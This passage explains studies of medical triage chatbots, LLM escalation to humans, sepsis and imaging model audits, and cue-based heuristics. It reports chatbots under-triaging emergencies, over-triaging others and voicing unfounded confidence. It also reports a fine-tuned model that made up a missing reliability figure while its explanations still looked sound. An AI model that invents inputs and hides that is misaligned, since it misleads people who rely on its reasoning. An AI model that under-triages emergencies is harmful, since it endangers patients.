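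The two versions of a scenario also differ in more than one way. The longer version adds vital signs, examination findings, a table of laboratory values with reference ranges and a sentence about results arriving in the patient's online portal, and a smaller share of its text concerns suicide. Any of these differences, or the length itself, could have affected the decision. To separate them, a tester could add an equally long neutral passage, then a table without medical content, then the results in a single sentence. Li and colleagues used a similar control in their couch question.

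The number of responses can also overstate how much the researchers tested. One reviewer objected that if race, gender and the other changes hardly affect the output, the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times. By the same reasoning, 16 banners out of 16 show that the result for one scenario was stable across small changes, which is weaker evidence than 16 independent scenarios would give. The researchers may also have run the second round of scenarios on a different version of the product, since OpenAI updates it without notice.

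Outsiders cannot tell whether the language model or a separate filter decided to show the banner. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe it as "platform-level", but their tests recorded only what appeared on the screen. The model might request the banner while writing its reply, or a smaller classifier might read the user's message, the reply or both. In the study's first scenario, the triage recommendations were the same with and without test results, but whether the banner appeared varied. That fits a separate filter, but a single model that made the two decisions separately could produce the same pattern.

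As with the refused biology requests in the previous section, the difference affects how to fix the problem. It also affects how to interpret the banner counts, which do not measure how often the reply itself urged the patient to get help.

According to the news story *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT should refer users to 988 when they express suicidal *intent*, and that ChatGPT Health works the same way. Intent is narrower than suicidal thoughts, so the system may have left out some banners by design. But this distinction could not explain why adding blood tests to the same patient's case made the banner disappear.

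### Reassuring signs in asthma and diabetes

The 51.6% rate of emergency under-triage (33 of 64 responses) comes from two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The tool recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient could breathe out at only about 60% of their best speed, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised. According to the guidelines the researchers used, this combination points to approaching respiratory failure. The tool's replies described the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then stressed that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not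 using the neck muscles to breathe, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The replies about ketoacidosis similarly mentioned that the patient was alert, could keep down sips of fluid and had normal potassium. Some named the condition correctly but still did not advise sending the patient to hospital. All five of these misses occurred in the version with laboratory values, so the extra information may have made the advice worse by supplying normal results to cite. Across both emergencies, however, the difference between the versions was small enough to be due to chance.

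In these replies, the tool seems to have failed to act because an expected cue was absent. The patients lacked the obvious signs of an emergency, and the tool apparently gave that absence more weight than the warning signs it had found. But a model's explanation does not prove what determined its answer. The version without measurements left out the examination findings, which would include the neck muscles, yet the tool under-triaged it in 15 of 16 responses, compared with 13 of 16 for the fuller version. Deleting only the remark about full sentences would have been a more direct test.

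The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The tool sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department, which supports the idea that it recognises emergencies by their classic signs. The headline rate also depends heavily on the choice of cases, since pooling all six scenarios would lower it from 52% to 17%. A reviewer similarly noted that the tool seemed to do better with emergencies than the paper had first suggested.

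### A relative who plays the symptoms down

The variants in which a friend or relative made light of the symptoms are closer to a proper paired test, because the statement can be added without changing the medical facts. In edge cases, the tool's recommendation differed from its answer to the unmodified case in 32 of 240 responses with the statement and 8 of 240 without it. In clear cases where the patient needed to see a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the statement had no significant effect. The tool under-triaged 15 of 112 patients when the statement was included and 20 of 112 when it was not.

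The effect in edge cases is statistically solid but less alarming than it sounds. Only 21 of the 40 changed recommendations were towards less urgent care, so the statement seems to have made the tool's advice less stable at least as much as it made it less urgent. Two levels of urgency were acceptable in every edge case, and only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lower one. A remark from somebody who has seen the patient is also some evidence, though weak, of how ill the patient is, so using it to choose between two acceptable answers isn't clearly a mistake.

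Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. The estimate for race is uncertain enough that Ramaswamy and colleagues do not rule out a clinically important difference.

### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse Today, a British news site for health professionals, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The study's figures describe the product in January 2026 and, because of these updates, may not describe it now. Other researchers can test the objection about typical use, at least on similar models.

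Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, did so with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' capability. In the current version, they add "only" to that claim in the title and no longer maintain that natural conversation generally corrects triage failures.

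Their main experiment used the original 60 vignettes in the unmodified variant. They also rewrote each one as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts, and varied the form of the answer:

| Message | Answer | Overall accuracy | Under-triage of the two emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, no answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
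| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Two of the original findings held up. With the original prompt, the six models were about as accurate as ChatGPT Health had been on the same vignettes (80.0%). In the asthma case without measurements, they also sent the patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs, and no other format fixed this.

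Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not reproduce the high rate of missed emergencies. All the models sent the ketoacidosis patient to hospital in every run with the original prompt. They compare their rate of 16.7% with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which got one of the four unmodified emergency vignettes wrong. The 51.6% rate covers all 16 variants of each vignette, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only one variant of each.

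The 50% in the third row is close to the original headline, but the replies behind it typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. The four-level scale has no step between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and two language models acting as judges scored such advice as C, which counts as under-triage. Of all the free-text replies, 60% gave advice that depended on information the model did not yet have. A patient could provide it in a real conversation, but the test stopped after one reply.

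In a smaller experiment by the same group, with newly written cases, forcing models to choose a letter caused failures, whereas it had removed them in the larger experiment. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 25 runs with a forced letter and in all 25 with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

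The design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The paper describes the free-text and one-letter answers as "identical advice", but each format produced a new response, so a model may have recommended something different when it had to pick a letter. Scoring the same response in both ways would show whether the scoring made a difference. The original prompt also required an explanation, which the one-letter format did not allow, and judges scored only the free-text answers.

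This reply is good evidence against using 51.6% as a general failure rate for medical chatbots. It does not show that ChatGPT Health was safe, and it does not address the crisis-banner results, because the researchers accessed the models directly, not through a product with a banner. The right answer for the asthma case is also in dispute, since the clinician who audited a sample of the replies did not agree that the patient needed the emergency department.

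### Psychiatric emergencies without the usual signs

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found far fewer missed emergencies. They combined psychiatric conditions with types of risk to form 28 groups, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. For each group, a language model wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. A second model turned each case into a long message from the patient or someone close to them. The messages had to contain every fact needed for triage.

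The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. Nearly all their other mistakes were in the opposite direction. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Individual models differed considerably:

| | Emergencies missed | Correct on urgent cases | Correct on intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
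| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Grok-4 | 1 of 26 | 21 of 28 | 13 of 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies, but it treated 21 of the 28 urgent cases as emergencies. Llama 4 Maverick had the reverse problem. Among the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

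Much of the difference came from where each model set the cutoffs between urgency levels. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency, and Weilnhammer and colleagues raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% by relabelling each model's answers, without missing more emergencies. Adjusting thresholds can help more here than it could with the helpline's keyword, which sorted messages into only two groups. The relabelling worked on new wordings of the same cases, but it may work less well on new patients.

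Some of the over-triage may also reflect debatable labels. When the researchers used only cases on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed, and scored the chatbots against the clinicians' answers, the share of overly urgent answers fell from 36% to 23%.

Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Five under-triaged a patient with dementia and sudden confusion who was wandering and refusing food, fluids and essential medication. When chatbots under-triaged, they usually described the danger correctly but justified waiting because there was no suicide plan, violence or other standard sign of an emergency. In the case of a parent who could no longer care for three young children, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave more weight to the absence of self-harm than to the danger to the children.

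Suicide was the main risk in six of the 28 emergency cases, and none of the 23 misses involved those six. This suggests that the models relied heavily on talk of suicide or violence to recognise an emergency and did less well when the danger took another form. As with asthma, the evidence about the models' reasons comes from their own explanations.

Neither this study nor the one on ChatGPT Health shows how chatbots handle implied suicide risk, as when someone gives away possessions or says goodbye without mentioning death. Weilnhammer and colleagues spelled out all the relevant facts in every message. In the banner test, the scenarios with and without a suicide method described different patients. A suitable test would keep the patient and the danger the same, but state the intent openly in one version and only imply it in the other. It would also need harmless messages with similar hints,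 to measure how well chatbots distinguish them from real risk.

### When a model hands over to a human

A system could avoid some of these errors by passing uncertain cases to a person, if it can identify them. The confidence ratings in both triage studies were little help in doing so. ChatGPT Health's reported confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. In the psychiatric study, 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

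DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the handover decision directly. They gave eight language models yes-or-no predictions from records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, or whether readers found a comment toxic. After making a prediction, the model chose between acting on it and escalating to a human. Escalating has a fixed cost, and acting has a cost only if the prediction is wrong. The cost rule from the first section then says that the model should escalate when its probability of being right is below

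1 − C_escalation / C_error.

If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%.

The researchers also told the model how reliable a simple prediction would be in each case, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, they could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
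|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

The figures come from fitting a straight line to each model's escalation rates. A value above 100% means the line predicts that the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The curves were uneven, so the values are approximate, but the differences between models are too large to dismiss. GPT-5-mini would act on a prediction that is only slightly more than 50% reliable, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, would escalate most predictions that are 85% reliable. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

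The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred a model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it still escalated when they removed the reliability figure. The models were overconfident in 66% of the conditions tested. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

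### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

The next experiment tested whether a model would escalate more sensibly if someone told it the costs. The prompt stated that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and a decision counted as correct if it followed the 75% threshold:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
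| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length before answering. Reasoning alone did not help either, because the model made better predictions but escalated less. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change alone and most from both together. These results cover only two models, and the runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition.

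Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the reliability figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on film recommendations, which the training had not covered, and with cost ratios from 2 to 50.

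This success is narrower than it looks, because the test reduces the decision to one signal. The right choice depends only on the cost ratio and the reliability figure for a broad group of cases, such as all applicants with a credit score above 700. If one of those applicants had huge debts, a careful model might escalate the case, but the test would count that as a mistake whenever the group's figure was above the threshold. The trained model learned to extract a number and do arithmetic with it, which is the right rule for this test but gives the model no practice in noticing what makes a particular case unusual.

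When the researchers removed the reliability figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. Its overall score fell only to about 84%, because the exact figure rarely changes the decision at extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the model should hand over anything less than 98% reliable, so a made-up 80% leads to the same decision as most true figures. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters, the score dropped to between 48% and 68%. The model's arithmetic was still correct, so its explanations would have looked as sound as before to anyone who didn't know the figure was made up.

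## Audits of medical prediction models

When researchers removed the reliability figure from the escalation prompts, they learned how much the model's decisions had depended on it. An audit applies the same idea to a model built for real use. Auditors choose a suspect cue, remove it or hold it fixed, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. They can rarely retrain the model or edit its input, so they often work from records. They might keep only predictions made before the cue appeared, or compare only patients for whom the cue has the same value.

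The audits below mostly measure performance by the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick at random one patient who has the condition (a case) and one who doesn't (a non-case). Then

AUROC = P(the case has the higher score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every case above every non-case gets 1. An AUROC of 0.87 does not mean that the model is right about 87% of patients, though news reports often present the figure as accuracy. AUROC also does not depend on the alert threshold, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

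### Sepsis alerts and doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

The original Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good predictor of sepsis. But an alert that comes after the order gives the doctor little new information.

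Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model predicts sepsis before clinicians suspect it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. As signs of suspicion, they took orders for blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model on shorter and shorter parts of each stay:

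| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the last row is relevant to early warning. Its precision of 5% is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information.

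An order is relevant to whether the patient has sepsis, but not to whether staff need a warning, because they have already begun to act. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the researchers suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

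### How much of the fall comes from the orders

The model also has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record when the first sign of suspicion appeared, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If lack of data caused the same 0.09 drop in Epic's model, its use of orders explains only the remaining 0.06.

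The scoring method may also have lowered both models' measured performance. The researchers used each patient's highest score from the period studied. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours and so often had much more time to receive a high score. That might explain how the AUROC could drop below 0.5.

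The audit therefore gives good evidence that the model was of little use before clinicians became suspicious, and weaker evidence that its reliance on orders was the main reason. In the results for single orders, performance fell most when the researchers kept only predictions from before the blood cultures (0.53) and least when they kept only those from before the fluids (0.61). This could be because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, or because they tend to order cultures earlier than fluids, when the record contains less data.

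Becker's Hospital Review reported Epic's spokesperson as replying that organisations using the model with other workflows had published on its positive effect on patients. The model could help patients even if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion, because a reminder might speed up treatment on a busy ward. But Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner.

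At other hospitals, the original model also performed worse than its developer had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

### What the revised model does better

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these usage figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

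They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Like the Michigan audit, their study compared predictions from before the sepsis criteria with predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Precision at 60% recall | Median warning before first order |
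|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC falls by at most 0.03 when the orders are excluded, so the new version seems to depend on them far less. False alarms remain a problem, since 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The warning times cover only the patients it flagged correctly.

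Michigan's 0.80 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.47, because the older study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included people who came to the emergency department and went home. Many of these people clearly did not have sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below those who did. The original version, which ran in the background on the same visits, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria. At most sites, this was well above its score in the earlier Michigan study.

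Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on the mix of patients. They ran the new version of the sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so its scores could not influence care. Its AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

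They also repeated the Michigan audit. Keeping only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis used to train the model. Keeping only those made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 but raised a second measure, which summarises precision across all thresholds, from 0.24 to 0.38. The restriction probably changed which patients were left in the comparison, since precision rises when the condition is more common among the patients tested and should not rise because a model loses a useful cue. The lower AUROC therefore may not mean that the model relied on lactate orders.

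### Patients that no sepsis audit counts

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis, that patient therefore counts as a non-case, and the audit would record a correct alert as a false alarm. An alert could help patients with untreated sepsis the most, but Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves them out.

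Staff in the four health systems could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders used to define a sepsis case. The rate of sepsis did not change after the systems adopted the new version, which suggests this effect was small. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids the effect because staff did not see the alerts.

The formal onset of sepsis is also late by clinicians' standards. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The revised model's median warning before that onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. Sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a ward, so the comparison probably overstates how early clinicians would act in practice.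 Still, a model that predicts the formal onset a few hours ahead may not detect sepsis any earlier than a good doctor would.

### One score per patient or one per prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each prediction against the following eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

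They attribute part of this gap to the method that uses one score per patient, because the outcome determines which score is counted. For a patient with sepsis, the method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discards any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score in the whole stay. Most of the patients without sepsis at Tufts stayed only a few hours, so they had little time to receive a high score. At Michigan, where the patients without sepsis stayed for days, the same kind of scoring could instead have lowered the model's measured performance.

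Time since arrival may also be a cue. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and alerts were much more common in the first two hours than later. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This compares patients at the same point in their stay, so a model can't raise its AUROC by scoring new arrivals higher. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. They also evaluated single predictions but did not report holding the hour fixed. Local retraining could explain some of the difference too.

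Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to early false alerts muting later correct ones.

### Treatments and hospitals in chest X-rays

A medical prediction model can rely on signs of treatment instead of signs of disease. In the 2020 paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an image model that detected pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, and about 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

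The patients without a drain include those who still need a diagnosis, so the overall figure of 0.87 overstates how useful the model would be. The drain may not explain the whole gap, though, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see.

The pneumonia model described earlier, which learned to recognise the hospital from cues such as a metal token, comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. A model trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.82 on X-rays from a third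 source, Indiana University.

A model's score could fall at a new hospital for many reasons, such as different scanners or patients. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. The resulting model did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the model's score on images from those hospitals rose, and it no longer did as well at Indiana. This experiment gives stronger evidence than an audit of a finished model can, because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease, as in the planted-cue experiments.

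### Cancer biomarkers and tumour grade

A *biomarker* is a molecular feature of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that can guide treatment. Detecting one normally requires a laboratory test, but developers have trained models to infer biomarkers from microscope images of stained tissue, which hospitals already make. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) audited such models on data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

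Biomarkers often occur together. For example, colorectal tumours with a mutation in the BRAF gene often have microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore score well at predicting BRAF mutations by detecting visible signs of this instability. This could lead to the wrong treatment, because immunotherapy suits tumours with the instability, while different drugs target the BRAF mutation.

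A tumour's *grade*, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks, is another possible cue, and pathologists already record it. If 80 of 100 high-grade tumours and 20 of 100 low-grade tumours had a mutation, a model that used only grade would have an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 tumours. Within either grade, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.50. Dawood and colleagues looked for such drops by testing models among patients with the same grade, the same status on a related biomarker or a similar total number of mutations.

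The researchers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) include several results for grade. TP53 is a gene that often mutates in cancer, and the oestrogen receptor is a protein that helps doctors decide on hormone treatment:

| Prediction | AUROC, all grades | AUROC within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer (White patients) | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
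| TP53, endometrial cancer, original patient collection | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, second patient collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

Performance falls in every row but stays well above 0.50 in most. Those models were therefore using more than grade, though some of their remaining performance could come from other related biomarkers.

The most striking result in the replies is for a different TP53 model, whose AUROC among high-grade endometrial tumours was 0.70 in the original collection and 0.36 in the second. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between TP53 and high grade in the second collection. That can't be the full explanation, because a model that relied only on grade would score 0.50 when every tumour is high-grade. Either the model also used another feature whose link with TP53 was reversed in the second collection, or the group was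 small enough for chance to matter. Other models scored 0.53 and 0.60 on the same group.

### How much the models add to grade

The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone. It calls these accuracy scores, but they are probably AUROCs, the study's main measure. The study's abstract more cautiously describes the gain over what a pathologist can already infer as modest for "several biomarkers". The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) similarly reports that models using only grade "sometimes" came close.

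Two predictors can do equally well with different information, so similar scores don't prove that the image models rely on grade. The comparison is useful either way, because a hospital that already has the grade should judge a model by how much it improves on the grade, and five points is a small improvement. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can't replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which patients to test.

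### Other reasons for a fall within a subgroup

One reviewer argued that differences between populations might explain the results better than biology. The researchers replied that breast cancer patients with and without the biomarkers were similar in age and sex, and that the fall within grades persisted when they included only White patients. These findings make demographics an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out differences in how laboratories prepared or scanned the tissue.

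In the breast cancer rows of the table, the researchers trained a separate model for each grade. Each had fewer training examples, which could lower its score even if the original model used no shortcut. The endometrial rows are a fairer test because they seem to come from one model tested on all tumours and then on the high-grade ones. In the original collection, the endometrial score was only 0.06 lower on high-grade tumours than on all tumours.

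Patients within a subgroup also resemble each other more, which makes them harder to rank. The performance of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham fell from 0.89 to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. This drop does not by itself show that the model relied on a shortcut, because the wider group included patients who were sent home, and they are easier to rank against admitted patients.

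Holding grade fixed can remove part of the signal that a model ought to use. A mutation that makes cells look more abnormal also raises the grade, so comparing only tumours of the same grade hides one of the mutation's real effects. If a model scores lower within a grade, its overall score partly reflected differences between grades, but using those differences was not necessarily a mistake. The BRAF example is clearer because the model has to separate two conditions that need different drugs.

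### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced human-readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015.

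The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients described the data correctly, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this care lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the prediction to send patients with asthma home would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low.

The link between hospital and pneumonia in the X-ray study did not hold at a new hospital, but the link between asthma and survival would probably hold at any hospital that gave asthma patients the same intensive care. Testing the model on new patients would confirm the pattern, and removing asthma from the inputs would, if anything, make the predictions look less accurate. An audit that looks for a fall in performance could therefore miss this problem. The decision required knowing the risk of death without intensive care, and the hospital records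 contained little evidence of that.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected what it had learned about asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

In any audit, auditors can only test cues that somebody has suspected and recorded. Antibiotics were an obvious cue to test in the sepsis model because they were among its inputs, and cancer researchers already knew which biomarkers tend to occur together. Some tools search a dataset for risky cues automatically, but researchers found the asthma rule only because one of the models happened to be readable.

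## Studies comparing one-cue rules with rules that weigh several factors

Researchers found the asthma rule because they could read it. Rules that decide on a single cue are the easiest to read, and they are also quick to apply and need little data. Since the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that such rules can also be as accurate as methods that weigh all the evidence, and sometimes more accurate.

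### Take the best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Their cues were facts such as whether a city has a university or a football team in the top league. A cue *discriminates* between two cities if only one of them is known to have it, and its *validity* is

validity = P(the city with the cue is larger | the cue discriminates).

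The football cue has a validity of 87%. If you have heard of only one of the two cities, the rule called "take the best" picks that one. If you have heard of both, it checks the cue with the highest validity. If only one city has that cue, the rule picks that city and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next most valid cue, and it guesses if the cues run out.

Here are three invented cities, with the real validities of three cues:

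| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once hosted a major exhibition | 91% | Yes | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 87% | No | Yes | No |
| University | 71% | No | Yes | Yes |

The exhibition cue does not distinguish B from C, but the football cue favours B, so the rule picks B. The exhibition cue favours A over B, so the rule picks A without using the two cues that favour B. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this kind of rule *non-compensatory* because no combination of later cues can reverse the decision.

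In this case, ignoring the later cues is probably a mistake. The first cue's validity of 91% gives odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of A. The other two cues give odds of 6.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1 in favour of B. If the cues err independently, we can multiply the odds for B to get about 16 to 1, which outweighs the 10 to 1 for A and makes B more likely.

If the validities were 95%, 80% and 60% instead, the odds would be 19 to 1 for A and only 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 for B, so A would be the better bet. When each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the cues after it, take the best gives the same answer for every pair as weighing all the cues.

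When its best cue does not discriminate between the options, the take-the-best rule looks for another cue, whereas the helpline's keyword rule leaves a message in the queue if the keyword is missing.

### A tie over German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take the best on all pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues and simulated people who knew different amounts. They compared it mainly with *multiple regression*, which calculates the weights that best fit the known data and adds up the weighted cues. Take the best was right 65.8% of the time on average and regression 65.7%, but take the best looked up less than a third of the available information.

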